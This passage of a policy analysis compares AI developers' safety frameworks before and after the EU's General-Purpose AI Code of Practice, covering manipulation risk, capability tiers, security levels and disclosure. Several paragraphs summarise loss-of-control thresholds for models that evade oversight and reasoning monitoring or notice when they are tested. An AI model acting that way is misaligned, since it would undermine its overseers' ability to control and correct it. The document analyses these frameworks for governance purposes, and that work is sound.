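Commitment 4, on deciding whether risks are acceptable, has a less direct basis in Article 55. The article does not mention acceptance criteria or tiers, or expressly require a company to withhold a dangerous model. But a company that has to mitigate a risk needs some way to decide when it has done enough, and one that released a model knowing its safeguards were inadequate could hardly claim to have mitigated the risk. The article also covers risks from development, which supports the Code's rule that a company may have to stop before release. A duty to have some standard of acceptable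 risk therefore follows fairly naturally from the Act, but a requirement to express that standard as capability tiers does not, since a company could in principle use a limit on the probability of harm.

Meta has a better case on the other four commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises them as requiring a written safety framework, a Model Report before release, clear responsibilities with a "healthy risk culture", and records with published summaries where necessary. Article 55 mentions none of these. Another article of the Act requires technical documentation that includes test results, but a company has to give it to the AI Office only on request. A duty to publish summaries is particularly hard to derive from Article 55, which treats the information companies submit as confidential.

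The European Commission answers that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps companies meet those already in the Act. This reply is legally strong, because Meta was free to refuse and Article 55 expressly lets a company demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". If a measure in the Code goes beyond the Act, a non-signatory does not have to follow it.

The Code still affects companies that refuse to sign it. The European Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. Meta may therefore have to justify leaving out a measure that the Act never mentions. The Commission also notes in its 2025 guidelines that it can give a code "general validity" within the EU through a further legal act, which would make it harder to treat the Code as just one of several ways to comply.

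Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse. The Code relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", but Article 55 uses similar terms with far less explanation. A company that relies on the article alone has to work out for itself what "adequate" cybersecurity means and then persuade the Commission. Signing removes some of that uncertainty, but a signatory takes on detailed commitments without a guarantee that fulfilling them will be enough to comply.

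### What signing changes in law

The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory could in theory follow every measure and still break the Act, for example if a court read one of the Act's duties more strictly than the Code's drafters did. Signing does give the company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose.

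The Commission supervises signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the Code. Non-signatories have to report their own measures to the AI Office and, throughout each model's life, may receive more requests for information and for access to test the model. The Commission may also count a company's work under the Code in the company's favour when setting a fine. These benefits apply chapter by chapter, so xAI has them for safety and security but not for copyright.

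Signatories also had a period of leniency until 2 August 2026. The Commission promised that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and would not accuse it of violating the Act. It gave the security measures in Commitment 6 as an example of work that could take time. Separately, any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not its developer signed. This includes Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, if Meta had placed it on the EU market, but not any newer Meta model that counts as carrying systemic risk.

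A company joins the Code when a senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind it, signs a form. The company may later withdraw without losing access to the European market. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years. If it updates the Code, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so a company could decline a stricter text.

Signing affects risk thresholds mainly in the form they take. Suppose Birch, the invented company with a single, very distant cyber tier, had not signed. It could drop the tier and argue that it keeps cyber risk acceptable by limiting the estimated annual probability of a major attack. That would not satisfy Measure 4.1, which requires tiers based on capabilities, but it might satisfy Article 55. The AI Office could not object that Birch had broken a commitment to define appropriate tiers. It would have to show that Birch had failed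 to assess or mitigate the risk adequately, and it could ask for more evidence to do so. Meta could use its own safety framework to make this kind of argument.

A company that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom over its method but more explaining to do. Refusing does not clearly allow a higher risk threshold, because neither the Code nor the Act sets a level.

### The position of Chinese developers

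The large Chinese developers do not appear to have explained publicly why they have not signed. If a Chinese company has a model on the EU market that carries systemic risk, it has the same duties as Meta, including showing compliance by adequate means other than the code.

Many Chinese developers release models that anyone can download, and the Act treats some of these models more leniently. To qualify, a model must have no systemic risk and a free licence, and its developer must publish the parameters and may not charge for access or forbid commercial use. Developers of qualifying models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not need to appoint a representative there. All of these developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data.

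A developer with only such models would gain little from the safety and security chapter. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If a Chinese developer released a free model in the EU that exceeded the compute threshold for presumed systemic risk, it would need a representative, full documentation and some process for managing that risk, unless it successfully contested the model's classification.

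The absence of Chinese developers can also weaken the Code's requirements for companies that signed. If a non-signatory openly releases a strong model, some of the signatories' weaker models could fall under the security exemption in Commitment 6, or a signatory could argue that relaxing a threshold would add little risk beyond what the released model already poses.

### Does widespread signing show leverage or low cost?

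Many prominent developers signed the Code. The EU may have pushed them into commitments they would otherwise have avoided, or the Code may have asked for little that they were not already doing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration took the first view and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. He also noted that companies expected less scrutiny and smaller fines in return for signing.

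The number of signatures is a poor measure of the EU's leverage because developers can comply with the AI Act either by following the Code or by designing their own approach. Meta refused to sign the Code but stayed in Europe, so it must still comply with the Act. The EU's leverage comes from making compliance with the Act a condition of access to the European market. The signatures mainly show that most large developers preferred the Code to designing their own approach.

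xAI's choice is useful here because the same company, facing the same law and market, accepted one chapter and rejected two. A general wish to please the EU would not explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that xAI expected the safety chapter to cost it less, or agreed with more of it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the existence of earlier frameworks also suggests a modest cost, at least for the parts of the Code that concern thresholds.

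Some evidence suggests that the EU has leverage over developers. Signatories accepted mandatory outside assessment and a minimum security standard, although providers had opposed such terms during the drafting. They may have wanted easier dealings with the AI Office, but they may also have expected lenient enforcement. OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, that it had strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency "in line with the EU framework". That goes further than its 2025 statement, which stressed what it already did, but it does not establish that the EU caused the changes.

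How much signing burdens a company also depends on whether anyone checks its compliance. In November 2026, three civil society organisations wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also reports that the Commission had asked two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more details about recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. Signatories can still face such questions, which make their commitments harder to neglect.

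Stronger evidence of the Code's leverage would be a signatory taking a burdensome step it had not planned, such as delaying a release, paying for stronger security or tightening a threshold, and citing the Code as the reason. Comparing signatories with Meta could help isolate the effect of signing, since Meta did not sign but is under the same Act. That comparison could not measure the effect of the Act itself. A developer of similar models that does not sell in Europe would be a better comparison for that purpose.

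All the large signatories were still on the list five weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but that was too early to test whether they would stay if the AI Office judged their risk tiers too lax. A signatory in that position could tighten its tiers, dispute the objection, or withdraw from the Code and defend its thresholds under Article 55. Tightening them at real commercial cost would be good evidence that the Code has leverage over thresholds, while withdrawing would suggest that the company had signed because the Code didn't require it to change them.

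## Did companies' risk thresholds change after the Code?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all published new or revised safety frameworks since July 2025. All five now list harmful manipulation as a risk, and the Code is the most likely reason. The capability levels that trigger their commitments have changed much less. Google DeepMind added a lower threshold for weapons and raised its security standard, while Anthropic withdrew some of the promises attached to its thresholds. OpenAI's main threshold for biological weapons has barely changed.

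Outsiders can only partly determine why companies made these changes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without changelogs and stated reasons, it is hard to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or weakening them. Anthropic's changelog goes back to 2023 and explains many of its revisions, while Google's gives only dates for the versions before April 2026.

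### Harmful manipulation as a test case

Harmful manipulation is a good test of the Code's influence because the Code made it a mandatory risk category just after OpenAI had dropped it. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limited its "tracked categories" to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead deal with manipulation through its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release.

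Google made the opposite change five months later. Version 2.0 of its framework, released in February, had covered misuse and deceptive models (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025), released on 22 September, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in additional harm "at severe scale". Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

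Google attributed its manipulation threshold to its own research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the threshold built on work to identify how generative AI manipulates people, and they did not mention the EU. A company representative told Axios about a new set of tests that included studies with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). These tests make Google's explanation credible, but the law probably mattered too. Version 3.0 of the framework uses the AI Act's terms "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk", and sets out criteria for accepting risk, as the Code requires. Google's research may have enabled it to set a manipulation threshold at about the time the Code began to require one.

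Microsoft's original framework, from early 2025, tracked only weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft added manipulation in February 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", which closely follows the Code's definition, and has an entry for it in the appendix of capability thresholds.

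The evidence from xAI is more direct, because the company published three frameworks in less than a year. The August 2025 framework covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The December framework, which xAI said complied with California's Senate Bill 53, kept the same two (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 framework listed four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which had not been a category in the December version (xAI, 2026). In footnotes to the June framework, xAI credits the Code's safety and security chapter for the terminology and for the analysis that produced the list.

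Anthropic's documents show a similar sequence. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for the Californian law and "other regulatory requirements". The announcement listed the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic described the framework as also covering harmful manipulation. It probably added that risk in between, though the framework may have covered it from the start and the announcement left it out. Anthropic's separate voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

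OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The document serves both as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It defines three tiers for each of the other three mandatory risks but none for manipulation, which it treats as exploratory. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for those three risks. Much as it did in April 2025, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is probably a better way to address manipulation than testing before release.

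This falls short of Measure 4.1, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI may have defined tiers for manipulation in the fuller version it must give the AI Office. But the public evidence suggests that the Code led OpenAI to list manipulation as a risk again, not to set a threshold for it.

xAI's treatment of manipulation is also thin. Its 2026 framework has a subsection on each of the other three risks but none on this one. Its definition, "models with high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused", matches Google's almost word for word. Google and Microsoft have gone further by publishing thresholds, and Anthropic describes its compliance framework as having a tiered system for all the risks it covers.

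Meta, which refused to sign the Code, did not add manipulation to its framework. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier framework in 2026, defines catastrophic outcomes for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. This difference between Meta and the five signatories is what one would expect if the Code caused the change, but Meta is only one company and might have left manipulation out even if it had signed.

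### Google: a lower threshold and stronger security

Google revised its framework again on 17 April 2026, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the wording of version 3.0's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

The change between versions 2.0 and 3.0 is harder to interpret. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the strictest governance. A sharper definition could identify dangerous models more reliably, or it could exclude some that the old one would have included.

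Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which apply to less extreme harm than Google's existing thresholds. A model reaches the new level for weapons if it creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google then has to assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before releasing the model. Because a model would reach the new level before the old one, this is the clearest case of a company making its capability thresholds stricter after the Code.

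It is uncertain how much stricter the new levels make Google's framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the levels but points out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether an attack that killed 50 people would count as significant or severe. The two levels could be far apart, or a model could reach both at nearly the same time.

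The Code requires at least one tier that a company's models have not yet reached, which would push a company to add higher tiers as its models improve. It does not require a lower tier, such as the one Google added. The AI Act may still have influenced Google indirectly. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "significant" effects, which sounds like a lower bar than Google's "severe". In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to review whether the framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk". The same clause in version 3.1 refers to "significant and severe risk". Google may therefore have added the lower level so that its framework would cover everything the law covers, but it has not given that reason. It says the new levels help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

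Google made a clearer commitment on loss of control. Version 3.0 described a model with enough awareness of its situation and enough ability to avoid oversight that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. But Google called this level "illustrative" and set no rule for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 keeps nearly the same definition but requires Google to assess the risk periodically and to find it acceptable before releasing such a model to the public or using it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research.

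At the same time, Google removed a second illustrative level, for models that could undermine human control even while Google monitored their written reasoning. It still has two higher thresholds for models that accelerate or automate AI research, and it now treats that risk and misalignment together.

Some other changes give Google more discretion. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", an early warning, Google may now respond by updating that threshold if the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold. It may also wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards. Version 3.1 is slightly stricter in one respect, because it removes the words "for example" that introduced the conditions for accepting a dangerous model in the earlier version.

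The change to the security recommendations fits the Code best. Version 3.0 recommended the second of RAND's five security levels for models that reached the weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outside attackers who do not work for a state. The extra measures include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

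Commitment 6 of the Code requires companies to defend against those attackers. In version 3.0, Google had argued that the people most helped by a weapons-capable model were unlikely to be able to steal it. Google kept that argument in version 3.1 but raised the security level anyway, which suggests that something other than its own threat model prompted the change. In the changelog, Google states that the new level is meant to protect against these attackers, but not why it adopted the level then.

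The higher level is still a recommendation, and Google can accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. The recommendation also applies only to models that reach a threshold, whereas the Code's minimum applies to nearly every model with systemic risk. Google says its security often exceeds the recommended level.

Google also still lists weak safeguards on comparable public models as a reason to judge that a release adds little risk. The AI Office told signatories three months later that such clauses were for exceptional circumstances. If Google narrows the clause in its next version, that will be better evidence of EU influence than anything in version 3.1.

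### Microsoft: European rules on which models to check

Microsoft's framework contains the most direct evidence of EU influence on which models are covered. The company runs an initial assessment on every model subject to frontier rules under applicable laws, naming the AI Act, California's law and New York's RAISE Act. It uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, to decide which models need closer testing for dangerous abilities.

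Microsoft also assesses any model it has modified with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it does not know how much computing power another company used to train a model, it sets the cutoff at a third of 10^25 FLOP. Both cutoffs match the European Commission's guidelines on modified models. The Commission's guidelines can therefore affect whether Microsoft checks a model against its risk thresholds.

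Microsoft's thresholds themselves follow the Code's form less closely. Microsoft rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical, and describes its thresholds as "qualitative" because it wants flexibility while the science is immature. The Code requires measurable tiers, so the AI Office could reasonably ask how Microsoft decides that a model has moved from medium to high. Microsoft will release a model only if its rating is low or medium after safeguards, and promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. The revised framework adds loss of control and manipulation to the risks it covers, but there is no clear sign that Microsoft raised or lowered its existing thresholds.

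### Anthropic: weaker promises in a separate policy

Anthropic made the largest changes, and they mostly went against what the Code was meant to encourage. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it replaced that version with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and keeps this structure. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

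The difference matters most for highly capable models. One threshold concerns models that can replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It could therefore release a model with weaker safeguards than it recommends for such models.

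Anthropic cites competition as the reason for the change. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It says it might also pause in other cases.

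The thresholds became stricter in some ways and looser in others. The first weapons threshold still concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones. The second used to concern help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It now concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of rare experts to make a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold is stricter because such a team has fewer resources than a state, but looser because the team must be able to complete the whole process from design to release.

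Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research became looser in at least one respect. Anthropic dropped the lower of its two 2025 thresholds, which a model reached if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. A new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings may apply to some models earlier.

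No entry in the changelog mentions the Code. Anthropic writes that it wants its policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important, and that it will use separate documents where legal requirements differ. Its compliance framework can therefore meet EU requirements even if its voluntary policy diverges from them.

This arrangement may give the Code a different kind of influence. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic can justify proceeding partly because its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, although its board and an independent trust must approve if that argument plays a major role. Measure 4.2 of the Code has no such exception. As long as Anthropic remains a signatory, it is still committed to proceeding only if the risks are acceptable, even though it has weakened its own policy, but it also writes the criteria for what counts as acceptable.

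### OpenAI: old thresholds in a new document

OpenAI also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The older document can define risk differently from the new one and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Google has not split its framework, and the GovAI blog post argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to split theirs.

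OpenAI divided its thresholds into tiers because the Code requires them, but its threshold for weapons is almost unchanged. The second of the three new tiers covers models that give novices meaningful help, which is the same test as the High threshold in OpenAI's 2025 policy. The first tier covers minimal help, and the third covers models that let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or that can make a biological weapon without human help.

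OpenAI's thresholds for loss of control changed more. In 2025, OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement but treated long-range autonomy as a research topic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The new tiers are based on both a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. A model reaches the second tier if it works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of testing, including monitoring of its written reasoning. It reaches the third if it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

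It is unclear what OpenAI will do when a model reaches one of the new tiers. The Code requires at least a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, but OpenAI lists general safeguards without assigning particular ones to each tier. Its older, voluntary policy is more specific about when safeguards must be in place.

The two documents also differ on how competitors' releases affect OpenAI's decisions. In April 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The 2026 framework contains no such clause. It says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The 2026 wording is stricter, but OpenAI describes its practices as a combination of both documents and does not explain which one prevails if they conflict.

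### xAI: European wording without published tiers

xAI's 2026 framework adopts much of the Code's structure. The company commits to estimating the probability and severity of each risk, applying acceptance criteria with a margin of safety, and proceeding only if the risks are acceptable. It also commits to maintaining a "Security Goal", the Code's term, that covers non-state attackers, insiders and state-sponsored groups.

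Parts of xAI's new framework match nearly word for word the one OpenAI had published a month earlier. Both companies promise to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI defines tiers for three categories, but xAI defines none in its sections on identifying and accepting risks. These sections also contain no figures, although xAI had promised "quantitative thresholds" in its two 2025 frameworks. The new framework therefore resembles the Code more closely than the earlier ones did, but gives the public less information about xAI's thresholds. xAI may have given the AI Office more detail.

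This borrowing makes it harder to trace the Code's influence through wording. If three frameworks share a phrase, each company may have drawn it from its own reading of the Code, or one company's lawyers may have written it and the other two companies copied it. The Code influenced the wording in both cases, but only separate readings would suggest that all three companies had worked out what the Code required of them.

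### Companies with less evidence

Amazon has also published a framework. Mistral was not on METR's December 2025 list of companies that had done so, even though it had signed the Code and must define risk tiers for any model with systemic risk. The Code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Mistral may therefore have written its first thresholds without publishing them, which could be the Code's largest effect on any company's thresholds.

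Meta is a useful comparison because it did not sign the Code. In July 2025, it promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Its 2026 framework still defines thresholds by working back from catastrophic outcomes. Loss of control appears to be a new category, since the earlier framework concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The Code requires signatories to address loss of control. Because Meta seems to have added it anyway, it is harder to credit the Code when signatories did the same.

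The large Chinese developers are less useful for comparison, because a company without public thresholds has none to compare before and after the Code. A November 2025 table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compares the Code's rule on tiers with the frameworks of five American developers, but lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The lack of a framework might reflect weaker legal pressure, but Chinese developers also published little of this kind before July 2025.

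The table summarises the public changes. For Anthropic, it covers only the voluntary policy.

| Developer | Risks added | Form of thresholds | Level of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | New lower tiers; loss-of-control level now has consequences | Earlier trigger for weapons and stronger security; other levels unchanged since September 2025 |
| Microsoft | Manipulation, loss of control | Four qualitative ratings | No clear change |
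| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Recommendations for the industry separated from its own plans | Looser for AI research, mixed for weapons; weaker promises |
| OpenAI | Manipulation; broader loss of control | Three tiers each for three risks | Unchanged for novices making weapons |
| xAI | Manipulation | Code's acceptance process, but no published figures | Unclear |
| Meta | Probably loss of control | Still based on catastrophic outcomes | Unclear |

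### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 is the main alternative explanation for changes after the Code, because it also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and explain their thresholds. Like the Code, it lets companies decide where to set those thresholds. Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, which is the obvious reason why Anthropic and xAI published frameworks in the last two weeks of December 2025.

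OpenAI's 2026 framework combines language from the two laws, sometimes in a single sentence. It defines loss of control in the Code's terms, then adds conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which comes from the Californian law. Its reference to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage comes from the Californian law too. A company has to satisfy both laws on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its framework rarely shows which law prompted a particular tier.

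Manipulation is different because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, so xAI could write a framework for California without mentioning it. xAI's later revision, which added manipulation, is unusually informative because the company had already adapted to the Californian law, so that law cannot easily explain the addition.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws may therefore resemble each other because they drew on the same companies' frameworks, so similar wording does not prove that California borrowed from the EU. Companies invented the thresholds, lawmakers then required them, and companies have since revised them to fit the law.

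The Code could still affect frameworks written for California. METR quotes a clause of Senate Bill 53 that requires developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite the Code in that description. This would be a small Brussels effect, because the Code would shape documents that California law requires developers to publish. METR updated its template in November 2025 to meet both the Code and the California law.

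New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a weaker explanation. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027, so it cannot explain Google's changes in September. Microsoft lists it among the laws that determine which models the company checks, while OpenAI mentions only the Californian and European rules in its framework. The act closely follows California's law, so its separate effect on later frameworks would be hard to detect.

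### Better models, incidents and competition

Companies also had practical reasons to revise their thresholds. xAI writes that frontier models working as agents can already meaningfully help plan and carry out cyberattacks. Models have also become better at noticing when someone is testing them, which makes thresholds for deception more useful. These advances affected every developer, so they explain Meta's apparent addition of loss of control at least as well as European law does.

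Improvements in model capabilities explain companies' decisions about manipulation less well. Models probably became more persuasive over the same period, but OpenAI and Meta set no threshold for manipulation in response, and OpenAI still argues that testing before release is the wrong way to address it. Google is the exception, because its research programme gave it a reason of its own to act.

Recent safety incidents may have influenced some of the 2026 revisions, but neither Google's nor Anthropic's changelog gives one as a reason. Competition mainly pushed companies toward weaker commitments. Anthropic cites it as the reason it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards even if its rivals don't, and it also underlies OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals' releases. If the Code restrained these companies, it did so against that pressure, so an unchanged threshold could in principle be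 a success for the EU. No company has said that it kept a threshold because of the Code.

### Which changes came from the EU?

The EU's influence is most certain for two changes, because the companies' own documents show the connection. xAI added manipulation to its framework and cited the Code as the source, and Microsoft adopted the Commission's one-third rule for deciding which modified models to assess. Neither change made an existing threshold stricter.

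OpenAI's renewed attention to manipulation is nearly as easy to attribute to the Code. The company had dropped the risk a year earlier and brought it back in a document written partly for the Code, without changing its view of how to handle it. The case for Anthropic is similar but somewhat weaker, because it is unclear when the company added the risk. Google and Microsoft probably also acted partly because of the Code, though Google had its own research and Microsoft was adding loss of control at the same time.

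Google's stronger security is the best candidate for a case in which the Code raised a company's standards. The protections Google added closely match the Code's list of attackers that developers must, at a minimum, defend against. California's law, another possible cause, requires developers to describe their security but doesn't specify which attackers it must stop. The Code probably contributed to the change, but this isn't proven, because Google was revising its framework under several pressures at once and did not cite the Code.

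The evidence that the Code changed the level of companies' capability thresholds is weak. Google's lower weapons tier may reflect the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, but the evidence for this is a change of wording in one clause. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers are a response to two laws and to better models. Anthropic changed its thresholds for reasons unrelated to Europe, and loosened some of them. No company has published a framework that tightens an existing threshold for weapons or cyberattacks and gives the Code as the reason.

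This pattern follows the Code's text fairly closely. The Code names four risks, and companies added the one they had been leaving out. It specifies the minimum attacker that developers must defend against, and Google raised its security to match. It lets companies set their own capability thresholds, and they have mostly kept the ones they already had.

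## Did the Code change what companies document and disclose?

The Code requires companies to tell the AI Office far more about their risk thresholds than they have to tell the public. Before August 2025, no developer had to explain to the EU why it considered a model safe enough to release. Signatories must now give the AI Office that explanation for every model with systemic risk.

### What the AI Office receives and what the public can read

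Before the Code, European officials mostly relied on what companies chose to publish, such as safety frameworks and system cards (the safety reports that accompany many new models). The table compares what a signatory must now provide to the AI Office with what it must provide to the public.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, and each new version with reasons for the changes | A summary, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
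| Reasons for releasing a model | A detailed justification, with the safety margin and the conditions under which it would fail | A summary of the Model Report, on the same condition |
| Test results | Results with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs | A high-level description in that summary |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Dates or probabilities, with assumptions | No specific duty |
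| Outside influence on a release | Whether it affected the decision | No specific duty |

The company initially decides whether publication is necessary, and it can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards. Outside experts cannot find flaws in a threshold they have not seen, though the company could argue that publication adds nothing once the AI Office has the full file.

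OpenAI's public summary of its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, shows how much a company can omit. It contains no forecast of when a model will reach the next tier, although Measure 1.1 requires one in the full version. The summary also gives no figures for OpenAI's estimates of probability and severity, and doesn't state the size of its safety margins. The AI Office may have all of this information, but other readers can't tell whether OpenAI's full analysis includes it.

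No complete Model Report filed under the Code appears to be public. OpenAI says it documents its assessments in these reports and publishes details in system cards. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It skips the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

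Californian law probably did more than EU rules to prompt much of the new public material, such as Anthropic's compliance framework. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days, the deadline in Californian law. The Code's deadline of five business days applies to the copy that companies send to the AI Office. The Code's distinctive contribution is therefore the confidential documentation that the AI Office receives.

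### How companies describe their compliance

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI published a general account of how its practices fit the EU's rules. It listed testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers, its two safety frameworks, and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote that it had done much of this "for years". The account does not mention a specific risk threshold, or any release that OpenAI delayed or changed because of the Code.

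Its most concrete example is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI uses to help legitimate defenders benefit from its models while reducing misuse. Since May 2026, OpenAI has worked with EU and national cyber agencies to give defenders its most advanced cyber models. The programme changes more than documentation because it affects who can use a dangerous capability. But OpenAI connects it to a separate European Commission plan on cybersecurity, not to a requirement in the Code.

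Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a page on its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. On that page, Anthropic describes the compliance framework and the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months under its separate voluntary policy. These reports cover threats, safeguards, overall risk, and whether Anthropic has decided to continue developing and deploying its models. They partly overlap with the justification in a Model Report, so Anthropic publishes reasoning that the Code might let it keep confidential.

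Google, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have published general statements of this kind. Their frameworks come closest, particularly xAI's, which credits the Code in its footnotes.

### What outside assessments found

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the public frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria and explained each score. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8.

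SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four equally weighted categories: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores well if it makes specific commitments that an outsider could check. "We will" scores better than "we may consider", and a safeguard that the company specifies in advance scores better than a promise to develop one. The criteria do not reward strict thresholds as such, and SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well for defining its thresholds but still set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

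Companies did particularly badly on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. SaferAI wanted companies to express their tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none did. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company documented a process for setting its tolerance.

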